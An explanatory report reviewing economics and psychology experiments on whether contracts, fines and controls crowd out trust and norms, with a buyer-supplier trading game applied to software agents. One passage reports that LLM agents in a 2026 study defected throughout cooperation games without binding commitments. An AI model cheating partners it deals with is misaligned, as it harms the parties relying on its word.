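# Do enforceable commitments crowd out trust and informal norms among agents?

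## What binding commitments, trust and norms are

When two parties trade or share work, one usually has to act first, and it needs some reason to expect the other to keep its word. Formal enforcement comes from a third party, such as a court, or from a program that applies stated rules. The parties themselves and the people around them can also enforce promises informally, by taking their business elsewhere, passing on word of bad conduct, showing disapproval or shutting someone out. Economists, sociologists and legal scholars have long disagreed about how formal enforcement affects the informal kind. The question now also applies to software agents that buy, sell and negotiate for their owners, because a platform or code can automatically hold these agents to their promises.

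Suppose a bicycle maker needs two thousand wheel bearings by March. Its purchasing agent (for now, either an employee or a program) approaches a bearing firm's supplying agent. The supplier could ship what it promised, or it could use a cheaper steel that looks identical but wears out in a year. Without an enforceable contract, the purchasing agent has to work out how the supplier treated earlier customers, how much it wants the next order, and whether it tends to keep its word when nobody is checking. With a contract that fixes a hardness test, a delivery date and a sum the supplier owes if the bearings fail, the purchasing agent can place the order without forming much of a view of the supplier.

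In *Do formal contracts and relational governance function as substitutes or complements?*, Poppo and Zenger write that many scholars argue that formal contracts undermine trust and so encourage the opportunism they are meant to prevent. On this view, the buyer never learns what sort of supplier it has, and the supplier gets used to doing only what the contract demands. Others argue that a contract removes the worst risks, so that wary parties are willing to deal with each other, and goodwill grows as they do. Poppo and Zenger's data, from a sample of information service exchanges, fit the second view better. Managers who wrote more customised contracts also relied more on relational governance, meaning arrangements that rest on trust.

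Crowding out is a fall in voluntary cooperation, trust or norm enforcement caused by formal enforcement. Crowding in is a rise in any of these from the same cause. Two supports of cooperation are substitutes if having one lowers the value of the other, and complements if having one raises the value of the other.

### What a contract covers and what it leaves open

A binding commitment is a promise that something other than the promiser's goodwill enforces, by preventing or penalizing a breach. The bearing contract is one because a court would make the supplier pay. It is also an incomplete contract, meaning that it cannot specify or verify everything that matters to the parties. It covers hardness and dates, but not whether the supplier will call on the day it learns that its steel is running late, or how carefully it will pack the bearings. The part of performance that the contract leaves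 out is called the uncontracted margin.

Nearly every contract of any size has such a margin. *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness* (Frydlinger and Hart, 2019) gives the example of a health authority that pays a group of hospital doctors to look after patients. If fewer family practitioners care for their own patients in hospital, the hospital doctors' workload rises. The parties could not list every such event in advance. Both sides can see how much harder the doctors now work, but this is difficult to prove to an outsider, so a clause about it would be hard to enforce.

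In Frydlinger and Hart's model, a party that receives less than it feels entitled to retaliates by "shading", or cutting back on performance that no contract can enforce. This costs the other party a fixed fraction of the shortfall. If the doctors feel short-changed by 10 and the fraction is 0.3, the authority loses 3 without any breach of contract. A fully enforceable contract can therefore still go badly where performance can't be enforced, and any effect of enforcement on goodwill would matter a good deal there.

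### The trading game

A small game between a buyer and a supplier makes these ideas precise. The buyer decides whether to place an order. If it doesn't, each gets 4. If it orders and the supplier delivers honestly, each gets 10. If it orders and the supplier cheats, the buyer gets 0 and the supplier gets 16. Enforcement makes a cheating supplier pay the buyer an expected amount *t*, so cheating leaves the supplier with 16 − *t* and the buyer with *t*.

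The trading game simplifies a contract game from *More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001). In the original game, chance decides whether a supplier in breach is held liable, and a supplier that loses in court also pays the cost of the trial. The trading game leaves out trial costs and combines the chance of liability and the damages into one number, *t*. For example, if a court awards damages of 10 in half of all cases, *t* = 5. *More Order with Less Law* describes offering the contract as a matter of trust and performing it as a matter of trustworthiness. Similarly, ordering in the trading game can show trust and honest delivery can show trustworthiness, though both can have other causes.

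A supplier that cares only about money delivers honestly when *t* is above 6, because it then earns more from honest delivery (10) than from cheating (16 − *t*). Let *q* be the share of suppliers that would deliver honestly even when cheating pays better. If *t* is below 6, a buyer that picks a supplier at random expects 10*q* + *t*(1 − *q*) from ordering. It orders if this is more than the 4 it gets by staying out, so it must believe that *q* is above (4 − *t*)/(10 − *t*).

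| Expected payment *t* | Supplier's payoff from cheating | Buyer's payoff if cheated | Honest share the buyer needs before it orders | A supplier that cares only about money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | over 40% | cheats |
| 2 | 14 | 2 | over 25% | cheats |
| 5 | 11 | 5 | none | cheats |
| 7 | 9 | 7 | none | delivers |

In the row for *t* = 5, compensation is large enough that the buyer orders even from a supplier it knows will cheat, since it gets 5 by ordering and 4 by not ordering, but too small to stop the cheating.

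### Ways to bind an agent

Several devices can put a price on cheating or rule it out:

- A court orders the supplier to pay damages. The payment is uncertain and slow, and the buyer has to prove the breach.
- In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money, or a deposit from the supplier, and releases it when the goods pass an agreed check.
- A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out agreed terms automatically. It can do the work of escrow without a human holder, provided that the facts it depends on reach it in a form it can process.
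- Both sides can delegate their moves to a mediator, which acts for each of them according to who else has delegated. Suppose the mediator's published plan is to order and deliver honestly if both delegate, and to place no order if only the buyer does. A supplier that stays out then gets 4 instead of 10, so it has good reason to join.
- Programs can read each other's code before they act. A buying program could place an order only after checking that the selling program contains no branch that cheats. Human traders have no close equivalent.

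In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested mediators and contracts on LLM agents, which are large language models that act towards a goal through messages, tools or moves in a game. Their contracts, like *t* in the trading game, are payments between players that depend on what each player does. One of their games has nearly the same payoffs as the trading game, but the two players move at once and a cheat earns 20. Without binding commitments, the recent models they tested defected throughout.

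### Trust, assurance and norms

If the purchasing agent says it "trusts" the supplier when it orders bearings, it might mean that it thinks well of the supplier, or that the supplier would be foolish to cheat. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994) calls the first trust and the second assurance. It defines trust as a bias in how someone judges a partner about whom they have incomplete information, and assurance as the perception that incentives will lead the partner to cooperate. A buyer that orders when *t* = 7 has assurance, because a supplier that cheated would end up with 9 instead of 10. A buyer that orders once from a stranger when *t* = 0 can rely only on its opinion of strangers. This report keeps the distinction and from here on uses trust to mean willingness to be exposed to another agent's choice because one expects that agent to act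 well without being forced.

Repeated dealings can provide assurance without a court. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, define relational contracts as "informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships". Suppose the buyer and supplier play the trading game repeatedly, with an even chance of another round after each one, and the buyer stops ordering for good once the supplier cheats. A supplier that always delivers expects two rounds at 10 each, or 20. A supplier that cheats at once gets 16, then expects one further round at 4, which also makes 20. If the chance of another round is any higher, the supplier earns more by delivering than by cheating, even with *t* at zero. The buyer may feel warmly towards its supplier, but much of its confidence in the supplier is assurance.

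The question of crowding out therefore covers two losses. Enforcement might make people less willing to rely on others over whom they have no leverage, or it might weaken the informal leverage that repeated dealings give. Yamagishi and Yamagishi thought that this informal leverage could impede trust. They hypothesised that mutually committed relations (meaning staying with a known partner, not signing contracts) remove the uncertainty of dealing with others but become a liability as better opportunities grow elsewhere, and that trust in people generally helps someone leave. They assumed that such relations play a larger part in Japanese society, and surveyed 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents. The Americans trusted other people more in general and considered reputation more important, while the Japanese considered dealing through personal relations more useful. Most of the predictions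 held up, but these are questionnaire answers from two countries that differ in many other ways, so they don't isolate the cause.

A social norm is a pattern of conduct in a group that members sustain by how they react to those who follow or break it. If bearing suppliers usually warn customers early about delays, for example, that habit becomes a norm once others in the trade begin to think less of a firm that hides a delay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which people prefer to follow a norm provided they believe that others follow it and that others think it ought to be followed. Observed conduct is a poor guide to either belief. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but this need not involve a norm. Conversely, the entry cites an anthropologist's report on the Ik, starving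 hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that they would not have to share their catch. An observer would have seen little sharing, even though the norm of sharing was strong enough that people went out of their way to avoid situations where it applied.

### Three measurements of crowding

Contracts often increase cooperation, but they don't necessarily increase trust. In the trading game, if buyers believe that 30% of suppliers are honest, nobody orders when *t* = 0, because buyers need that share to be above 40%. When *t* = 2, they need only a little over 25%, so everybody orders. Trade goes from zero to its maximum even though the buyers' opinion of suppliers hasn't changed. When *t* = 7, every supplier delivers, so the honest share could fall from 30% to 5% with no visible effect on deliveries.

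Researchers can learn about trust only where enforcement is absent. This can mean terms that enforcement doesn't cover, the period after it ends, or partners it doesn't reach. Each of these has to be measured separately, but people often use results about one in arguments about another.

Conduct on the uncontracted margin is how the parties behave, while a contract is in force, on matters it doesn't cover. Lazzarini, Miller and Zenger (2004), in *Order with Some Law*, ran an experiment that varied the cost of contracts and the extent of repeated dealing. Contracts covering the terms that could be contracted helped the parties keep to the terms that could not, and this effect mattered most when further dealings were unlikely. This is crowding in, but trust may not have grown. A contract that makes a relationship more profitable also gives both sides more to lose by spoiling it, which is assurance.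 Field data are subject to a further difficulty, because firms that already trust each other may be more willing to spend time on a detailed contract, and this could partly explain Poppo and Zenger's finding.

Conduct after removal is how agents behave once enforcement stops. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes an experiment by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan. One player could keep $8 or pass it on, in which case it tripled to $24, and the second player could then split the money evenly or keep $20 and return $4. Some first players heard that the second player had opted for a binding contract, and after two rounds heard that the same player had now rejected it. Their trusting choices fell from 100% to about 40%. The fall alone is weak evidence that their opinion of the second player had changed, since buyers in the trading game would also stop ordering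 if *t* went from 7 back to 0, even with their opinions unchanged. But players who never had contracts made trusting choices about 86% of the time at the start, and their trust did not decline in the third round, so the players who lost a contract ended up well below them. This gap could come from having had a contract or from the partner's decision to reject it. A partner who turns down a contract after accepting it twice has given some grounds for suspicion, and a contract that simply expired might have done less harm.

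Experiments have produced conflicting results on how people behave towards other partners, the measure that bears most directly on society at large. Simpson and Eriksson (2009), in *The Dynamics of Contracts and Generalized Trustworthiness*, found that people who had been under contracts behaved less trustworthily in later interactions without one, which they attributed to contracts weakening the inner motive to act well. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, had groups play two identical public good games, in which members choose how much to contribute to a shared benefit, and enforced cooperation in only one. Cooperation generally rose in the other game as well. The 2017 working paper reported a spillover of up to 30 to 40% of the direct effect, and better expectations of others' conduct "even toward strangers".

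Differences between the two designs could explain the disagreement. Simpson and Eriksson looked at what people did once the contract no longer constrained them, while in the public good experiment enforcement continued alongside the unregulated game. The kind of enforcement may matter too. In the simulated online market of Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, reputation systems could strengthen trust and trustworthiness towards people in general, but contracts and repeated dealings with the same partner did not.

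## How penalties can weaken the motive to keep one's word

The idea that contracts can weaken an inner motive to act well is much older than Simpson and Eriksson's experiment. Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying people for blood could put off people who had been giving it freely. Few economists believed him. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), Bowles and Polanía-Reyes say they think those economists had good reasons to doubt him at the time, because there was little hard evidence that motives such as altruism had much influence on behaviour, and even less that payments undermined them.

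Bowles and Polanía-Reyes begin their review with a story from the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked at the White House in the early 1950s. Friday meetings often ran late, the chairman would suggest continuing on Saturday morning, and nobody objected. Then the president ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, and the Saturday meetings almost stopped. The pay may have turned a privilege into a chore, but it also gave whoever called the meetings a reason to stop calling them, so the story illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

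The economist Bruno Frey, who co-wrote the contract game behind the trading game, generalized the idea in *Not Just for the Money* (1997). In his motivation crowding theory, a payment or penalty changes both what an act costs and how much people care about acting well for its own sake. It can make them care more or less, and Frey expected them to care less mainly where they feel controlled. A supplier that would once have been ashamed to ship cheap steel might come to see the damages as the price of shipping it.

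### A penalty that is too small

In the trading game without a contract, a supplier gains 6 by cheating. If the manager who decides what to ship would feel guilt as bad as a loss of 7, the supplier delivers honestly.

Now the buyer adds a clause with an expected penalty of 3. If the guilt stayed at 7, the penalty and guilt would total 10. But suppose the manager now sees cheating as something the firm can pay for, and the guilt drops to 2. The total is then only 5, and the supplier cheats. The buyer collects 3 in compensation, which is less than the 4 it would have had by not ordering. With a penalty of 8, the supplier delivers honestly again, even if the guilt is still 2.

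| Situation | Penalty | Guilt | Total cost of cheating | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 7 | 7 | delivers |
| Small penalty | 3 | 2 | 5 | cheats |
| Large penalty | 8 | 2 | 10 | delivers |
| Contract ends, guilt recovers | 0 | 7 | 7 | delivers |
| Contract ends, guilt stays low | 0 | 2 | 2 | cheats |

A penalty can increase cooperation even if it reduces goodwill. Suppose half the suppliers feel guilt of 7 and the other half feel none. Without a contract, a buyer that picks a supplier at random expects 5 and places the order. With a penalty of 3, every supplier cheats, the buyer expects 3, and trade stops. With a penalty of 8, every supplier delivers and the buyer gets 10. The buyer does best with the penalty of 8, even though it removes most of the suppliers' guilt, as long as the contract stays in force and covers everything the buyer cares about.

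### The presence of an incentive and its size

In this example, guilt falls to 2 as soon as there is any penalty, however small. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this categorical crowding, in which the mere presence of an incentive changes the motive. In marginal crowding, the change depends on the incentive's size. They combine the two in a model of a citizen who contributes to a public project and may receive a subsidy *s* for each unit contributed. With a subsidy in force, the strength of the citizen's moral motive is

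λ₀ (1 + λ_c + λ_m *s*)

where λ₀ is its strength with no subsidy, λ_c is the categorical effect and λ_m the marginal effect. Negative values of λ_c and λ_m mean crowding out, and positive values mean crowding in. The citizen's whole reason to contribute is this motive plus *s* plus a personal share of what the project yields.

The same formula fits the supplier's guilt if *s* is the penalty, λ₀ is 7, λ_c is −5/7 and λ_m is zero. Introducing a penalty then changes the cost of cheating by *s* − 5, so a penalty of 3 lowers it by 2 and a penalty of 8 raises it by 3. Under marginal crowding, suppose guilt instead fell by half a point for each point of penalty. A penalty of 3 would then leave guilt of 5.5 and a total cost of 8.5. The penalty would still help, but it would raise the cost of cheating by only 1.5. Marginal crowding alone would make a penalty backfire only if each point of penalty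 removed more than a point of guilt.

The model also implies that penalties can weaken the motive to keep one's word most in people who start with the strongest motive, since both effects multiply λ₀. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite three experiments that measured people's social motives separately from their response to incentives and found more crowding out among those with stronger initial motives. If this holds generally, a weak penalty most reduces the motive of the suppliers who were most likely to keep their word without it.

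Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala had 192 German students contribute to a public good, in some cases with a bonus for the highest contributor. Without a bonus, purely selfish players would have given 25 units, and the students gave 37. A low bonus made no significant difference. With a high bonus, selfish players would have given 50, and the students gave 53. Total contributions rose by 16, but the voluntary part, meaning the amount beyond what selfish players would have given, fell from 12 to 3. By drawing a straight line through the two bonus conditions, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimated that the mere presence of a bonus removed 21% of the voluntary contribution, and that crowding out cut the effect of each further unit of bonus by 26%. A line through two points is weak evidence for those percentages, but the rise in the total and the fall in the voluntary part do not depend on it.

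Other experiments are closer to the case of the supplier who stops feeling guilty. People told James Heyman and Dan Ariely that they would be much less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van for a small payment than for nothing. They said they would be more willing for a moderate payment than for nothing.

The full review covers fifty studies by economists, with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries. In 49% of the studies, the results fitted a framing explanation, in which the incentive suggests what sort of situation people are in and so how they should behave. Smaller shares fitted explanations based on what an incentive reveals about whoever imposes it, or on a dislike of being controlled. But 31% of the studies showed crowding in. In one of them, Juan Camilo Cárdenas had Colombian villagers play a game about extracting a shared resource, like the forests and fisheries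 such communities live on. With no penalty, they took 44% less than selfish players would have. With a small fine, they took 55% less than the selfish level, so the fine seems to have strengthened their restraint as well as adding a cost.

These shares do not measure how often crowding out happens in ordinary commerce, because nearly all the experiments involved sharing or social dilemmas, where people have some goodwill to lose. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that the experiments provide little evidence about how incentives affect shopping or cleaning hotel rooms.

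### The Haifa day-care fines

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000). For twenty weeks in 1998, they recorded late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents came late. The parents' contract gave the closing time but not the consequence of missing it.

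After four weeks, six centres that the researchers had picked at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) per child for parents more than ten minutes late. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and a parking fine was 75 shekels. The six centres had each averaged 8.0 late pick-ups a week in the first four weeks, and they averaged 16.4 while the fine was in force. They cancelled the fine without explanation at the start of week 17, and the average over the last four weeks was 18.7. The other four centres, which never had a fine, averaged 10.0, 9.2 and 8.3 over the same three periods.

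Gneezy and Rustichini's title, "A Fine Is a Price", gives one explanation. Before the fine, parents may have seen the waiting teacher as doing them a favour that they should not take advantage of. Afterwards they were buying extra childcare at a low price and had no reason to feel bad about buying a lot of it. This is categorical crowding, and it explains the rise in late pick-ups well. It explains less well why lateness stayed high in the last four weeks, when the fine had been removed and the teacher was again staying for nothing. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini had to suppose a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity".

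They also offered an explanation in which the parents are entirely selfish. At first, parents don't know what the centre will do if they are late too often. It might even expel the child, so they are careful. When the centre responds with a 10-shekel fine, they conclude that it is mild and that nothing worse is coming. They come later and later as they test this, which matches the gradual rise in lateness over the first three or four weeks. Cancelling the fine doesn't make the centre look tougher, so they keep coming late.

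The two explanations have different implications for trust. If parents had held back from coming late out of consideration for the teacher, the fine crowded out goodwill. But if they had feared an unknown penalty, the centre had been relying on a form of assurance all along, and the fine replaced a vague threat with a small, known one. Gneezy and Rustichini wrote that their data could not refute either account. In support of the first, they mention another of their experiments, in which students answered fifty IQ-test questions. Those promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing. These students faced no vague threat, though the experiment tested a reward rather than a penalty.

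The fine was also very small, and Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large one would have worked. A French city later began to fine late parents at its day-care centres, and the result after a year was the opposite of the one in Haifa. That fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The city had involved parents in planning it, justified it by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, and kept the power to exclude a child as a last resort. The two schemes differed in so many ways that we cannot tell which differences mattered. The French result would fit either account, because the city's message kept lateness a matter of consideration for others, and the threat of exclusion meant that parents could not assume the fine was the worst that might happen.

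### Paying for effort

A fine for lateness punishes something easy to observe. Much of what a buyer wants from a supplier, or an employer from a worker, is harder to specify. Economists study this problem with gift-exchange experiments, in which a participant acting as employer offers a wage, and another acting as worker can accept it and then choose how much effort to make. Effort costs the worker something but benefits the employer more. A selfish worker would take any wage and do the minimum, yet many participants respond to a higher wage with more effort.

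In Fehr and Gächter's *Do Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation?*, explicit incentives reduced effort below what workers gave under a plain wage, and the two sides together earned less. Employers still preferred the incentive contracts because they kept a much larger share of the smaller total. Such contracts can therefore spread even where they make cooperation worse overall, if the party that chooses the terms gains from them.

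Fehr, Klein and Schmidt, in *Fairness and Contract Design* (2005), ranked the contracts differently. Paying a generous wage up front and relying on the worker's goodwill was less efficient than using explicit incentives. The most efficient contract was one in which the employer promised a bonus for good work but was free not to pay it. Goodwill helped in their experiment too, but it helped most when the employer could use it to reward work already done.

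Since such experiments differ in many details, Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2025), in *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, ran eight of them under one set of rules, with 500 students in Switzerland. Workers chose an effort level from 1 to 20. Each unit was worth 35 to the employer, and each unit above the first cost the worker 7. Under an incentive contract, the employer named an effort level and set a fine for falling short of it or a bonus for reaching it, of up to 80 in either case. Effort of 12 cost the worker 77 and effort of 13 cost 84, so no fine or bonus could make it worthwhile to go beyond 12. Any higher effort depended on voluntary cooperation, which could raise the pair's joint gain from 343 at effort of 12 to 567 at effort of 20.

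The students played in blocks of ten rounds, some with a new partner each round and others with the same partner throughout. The table gives average effort under plain wages, except where it shows incentives.

| Partners and contracts | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, plain wages throughout | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| New partners, incentives first | 6.3 (incentives) | 1.8 | not played |
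| New partners, incentives in the middle | 5.3 | 7.7 (incentives) | 3.0 |
| Same partner, plain wages throughout | over 12 | over 12 | 16.9 |
| Same partner, incentives in the middle | over 12 | over 12 (incentives) | 12.6 |

Among people who kept changing partners, incentives raised effort while they lasted, contrary to Fehr and Gächter's result. Effort still stayed far below the 12 that employers could have enforced. Voluntary effort beyond the contract almost disappeared. When the fine or bonus was large enough to cover the cost of the effort requested, about three-quarters of workers gave exactly that effort, nearly a fifth gave the minimum, and almost nobody gave more, even for a higher wage. An employer who asked for 11 when 12 was enforceable usually got 11. Calling the incentive a fine or a bonus made no consistent difference.

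Pairs who stayed together, by contrast, reached high effort on plain wages, and incentives added nothing significant. In 82% of the incentive contracts these workers accepted, the employer had asked for more effort than the fine or bonus could enforce. Workers often supplied it anyway, giving 20 in 72% of the cases where the employer asked for the full 20. Effort under these contracts was about as high as under plain wages, so an incentive clause did not by itself spoil cooperation between established partners. When the fine or bonus was large enough to enforce the effort requested, effort was no higher than between strangers. However, there were only 53 such contracts, and employers may have turned to them where the relationship was already going badly.

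Workers' earlier experience affected how they responded to pay, too. Some contracts between changing partners also required more effort than they could enforce, which gave a selfish worker the same reason to shirk as a plain wage would. Workers who had first spent ten rounds on plain wages gave more effort for better pay under these contracts, as they would for a plain wage. Among workers who had started with incentives, effort was unrelated to pay. To check whether the missing link could be due to chance, Gächter and colleagues drew 500 random samples of the same size from rounds in which nobody had yet faced an incentive. Better pay went with more effort in nearly all of them.

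### After the incentives end

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes use their own diet to explain the difference between a temporary and a lasting change of motive. Both ate more pasta after moving to Italy. Returning to potatoes and arepas back home would show that their taste had depended on where they were, while continuing to eat pasta would show that it had changed. They treat crowding that outlasts an incentive as a sign of lasting change, but warn that it usually has other possible explanations.

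In the Swiss experiments, effort stayed low after plain wages replaced the incentives. Among students who changed partners, those who had started with incentives averaged an effort of 1.8 over the next ten rounds, compared with 4.2 in the same rounds for those who had known only plain wages. Inexperience with plain wages is unlikely to explain this, since students who began the experiment with plain wages were just as inexperienced and averaged 4.5. For those who had ten rounds of plain wages before the incentives, the later shortfall was about half as large and not statistically significant.

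The largest gap was among pairs that stayed together. Effort ended at 12.6 in pairs that had been through a spell of incentives and at 16.9 in pairs that had not. The pairs with incentives had returned to their starting level, while effort in the other pairs had kept rising, so the incentives seem to have interrupted the growth of cooperation more than they destroyed existing cooperation. Part of the gap may reflect practice, since by the last block the pairs without incentives had spent twenty rounds learning to cooperate on plain wages and the pairs with incentives had spent ten.

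Much of the damage came from the employers. After the incentives ended, they offered lower wages, and workers gave less in return. Paying in advance counts here as trusting the worker, so the lower offers were a loss of trust by the party that the incentives had protected. This was partly a reasonable response to experience, because the less effort an employer had received under incentives, the less that employer tended to offer afterwards. Workers also changed. At a wage of 200, the estimated chance that a worker would do the minimum was 64% for those who had started with incentives and 47% for those who had not.

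This process differs from the one in the guilt calculation, where the supplier's own motive weakens. Here the buyer can start it by placing a less generous order, because during the contract years it learned to expect no more than the contract required. This process may also be easier to reverse. Among workers who gave more than the minimum, better pay still led to more effort after the incentives had ended. The link was somewhat weaker for workers who had started with incentives, but an employer willing to risk paying a good wage could still get a good return from them.

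## How asking for guarantees can signal distrust

Workers can often tell what an employer thinks of them from the terms it offers. Similarly, a buyer that asks for a guarantee may reveal that it doubts the supplier, and the supplier may then make less effort to prove the buyer wrong.

Suppose the bearing buyer can place a plain order, or can spend 0.3 on legal fees to add a clause that makes a cheating supplier pay it 1. The clause is worth the fees only if the buyer thinks the chance of cheating is above 30%. The supplier can therefore infer that a buyer who leaves the clause out thinks honest delivery is at least 70% likely, while a buyer who insists on it puts that chance between about 37% and 70%. Below about 37%, the buyer would not have ordered at all.

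Now suppose the supplier's manager feels worse about letting down a buyer who expected honesty than one who half expected to be cheated. Say the guilt from cheating is 8 times the buyer's confidence, and buyers' confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. After a plain order, the manager's best guess is that the buyer was 85% confident. The guilt is then 6.8, more than the 6 the supplier would gain by cheating, so it delivers. After an order with the clause, the best guess is about 53%. The guilt is then 4.3, and the penalty raises the total to only 5.3, so the supplier cheats.

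This mechanism depends on what the supplier infers about the buyer's beliefs. A dislike of being controlled doesn't require that inference, since a manager who resents losing a choice could resent the clause just as much if a law required it. The inference is also unnecessary if the supplier simply treats the penalty as the price of cheating.

Guilt is only one possible reason that inferring distrust can affect people's effort. Kessler and Leider (2014) review several models of this link in *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control*. In Dirk Sliwka's model, people are unsure whether those around them mostly act selfishly, and when someone better informed controls them, they take it as a sign that others do. In Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson's model, people want to be well thought of, especially by those they respect, and they care less about the opinion of someone who has shown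 distrust.

### The minimum-transfer experiment

The best-known test is Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One participant, the agent, had 120 units and could pass any number of them to another, the principal, who received double. Before the agent decided, the principal could either leave the choice open or force the agent to pass at least a small minimum. In the version with a minimum of 10, the 72 agents passed an average of 23.0 units when free to choose and 17.5 when the principal imposed the minimum. After doubling, the principal received 11 fewer units on average when imposing the minimum.

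The agents correctly believed that principals who imposed the minimum expected smaller transfers than those who didn't. Most agents who cut their transfers said they saw the minimum as both a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. Their answers support both explanations for the cuts, and the averages can't separate the two.

Control in this game raises the transfers of selfish agents but can lower those of generous ones. Suppose four in ten agents would pass nothing if left free and the other six would pass 40, for an average of 24. If a minimum of 10 is imposed, the selfish agents' transfers add 4 to the average. But if the generous agents react by cutting their transfers to 30, the average loses 6 and ends at 22. With a minimum of 20 and the same reaction, the selfish agents add 8 and the average rises to 26. Kessler and Leider call the generous agents' reaction a hidden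 cost of control, and use "average cost of control" for cases where it outweighs the gain from the selfish agents.

Later experiments have usually found that control has a hidden cost, in that some agents give less when controlled, but not that it lowers the average amount given. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated two of Falk and Kosfeld's treatments four times, with 476 participants. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but usually not enough to significantly undermine the benefit of control. However, answers to a questionnaire about hypothetical workplaces closely matched the original ones. To find out why, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues ran the game with 228 more people, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. In that version, the hidden costs significantly outweighed the benefits. People seem more willing to punish distrust when they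 lose no money by doing so, so surveys may overstate the damage.

A smaller replication by Petra Hagemann found a gap of 5.3 units, almost the same as Falk and Kosfeld's 5.5, but its 30 agents per treatment were too few to rule out chance. *Social Distance and Control Aversion* (Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2015) let principals require an effort of 1, 2 or 3 on a scale up to 10. Principals gained from control both in the laboratory and online, and mostly chose the strictest level. The payoffs favoured control, since raising effort from 1 to 3 cost the agent 3 and brought the principal 28. Agents reacted more negatively in the laboratory, where participants had seen each other on the way in. This fits Bruno Frey's view that control does more harm in close relationships.

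But close relationships also usually last longer, which may have the opposite effect. *Should transparency be (in-)transparent?* (2021) describes an experiment in which team members could choose to observe a partner's effort before deciding on their own. The researchers found no significant cost of control and attributed this mainly to repeated interaction. Over many rounds, partners get better evidence of each other's intentions than a single request to monitor provides.

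In their own experiment, Kessler and Leider found that control left principals worse off only when one side imposed it on the other, the required minimum was too low to get much out of selfish agents, and agents were already giving a lot without it. A buyer that demands a token guarantee from a supplier that already performs well comes close to meeting all three conditions. In other cases, control has rarely left principals worse off.

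### Holding back a fine

If asking for a guarantee signals distrust, then choosing not to ask might signal trust. Fehr and Rockenbach tested this in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (2003) with students in Bonn, who each played once with an anonymous partner. An investor and a trustee both started with 10 units. The investor could send some of them to the trustee, who received triple the amount. The investor also named the sum the trustee should send back. In one condition, the investor could only ask for this sum. In the other, the investor could also announce in advance that the trustee would be fined 4 units for returning less. The fine went to the experimenters, so the investor gained nothing from it directly.

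| | No fine available | Fine available but held back | Fine threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 15 | 30 |
| Average sent | 6.5 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Average returned | 7.8 | 12.5 | 6.0 |
| Share of the tripled sum returned | 41% | 48% | 30% |
| Investor's final payoff | 11.3 | 13.8 | 9.2 |

Trustees returned the most to investors who could have threatened the fine but did not. These investors had also sent more, which explains part of the difference. After allowing for the amounts sent and requested, Fehr and Rockenbach estimated that threatening the fine reduced the return by 4.56 units.

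Access to a fine did not make trustees much less generous overall. Trustees returned about 8.2 on average in the 45 pairs with access to a fine and about 7.8 in the pairs without, though investors had also sent a little more in the pairs with access. Investors earned about 10.7 on average with access and 11.3 without. When a fine was available, trusting investors could show their trust by forgoing it, and their gains offset much of what the other investors lost. Likewise, in the trading game, a plain order shows more confidence if the buyer could easily have had a contract than if there is no court nearby.

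Two-thirds of investors threatened the fine anyway. To see whether they had misjudged its effect, Fehr and Rockenbach showed these results to 50 new investors before they chose, and 34 still threatened it. The researchers concluded that many investors wanted to punish cheats even at some cost to themselves.

The threat of a fine reduced returns mainly when investors asked for more than two-thirds of the tripled sum, the share that would leave both players with the same payoff. Trustees facing these larger requests returned 22% of the tripled sum under threat of a fine and 60% when the investor chose not to threaten one. When investors asked for two-thirds or less, trustees returned 35% and 43% respectively, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Trustees may therefore have been objecting to investors who used a fine to take more than their share, rather than to being distrusted.

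### Fines that nobody chose

In *When Punishment Fails*, Houser, Xiao and colleagues (2005) tested the role of intentions more directly. They ran nearly the same game with 266 pairs in the United States. In 149 pairs, the investor chose whether to threaten a $4 fine. In the other 117, the experimenters drew envelopes from a box in front of the trustees to decide who would face the fine. The investors knew nothing about the fines until the end, and the trustees knew this. A fine assigned by the draw could not reveal the investor's opinion of the trustee, so if distrust was the problem, it should have done less harm.

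Among trustees who received a fair request, those facing a fine returned about 32% of the tripled sum, whether the investor or the draw had imposed it. There was also no sign that trustees returned more when the investor chose not to impose the fine than when the draw spared them.

The size of the fine relative to the request did matter. When investors asked for less than $8, trustees facing the fine returned 43% of the tripled sum, compared with 26% for those not facing it. When investors asked for $8 or more, trustees returned 22% with the fine and 30% without it. The second gap could be due to chance, but the pattern of choices clearly changed. Without a fine, trustees typically returned part of what the investor wanted, but when the fine was small relative to the request, they most often returned nothing. Houser and colleagues suggest that the threat shifted people's attention from norms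 to earnings, which is close to the idea of a fine as a price.

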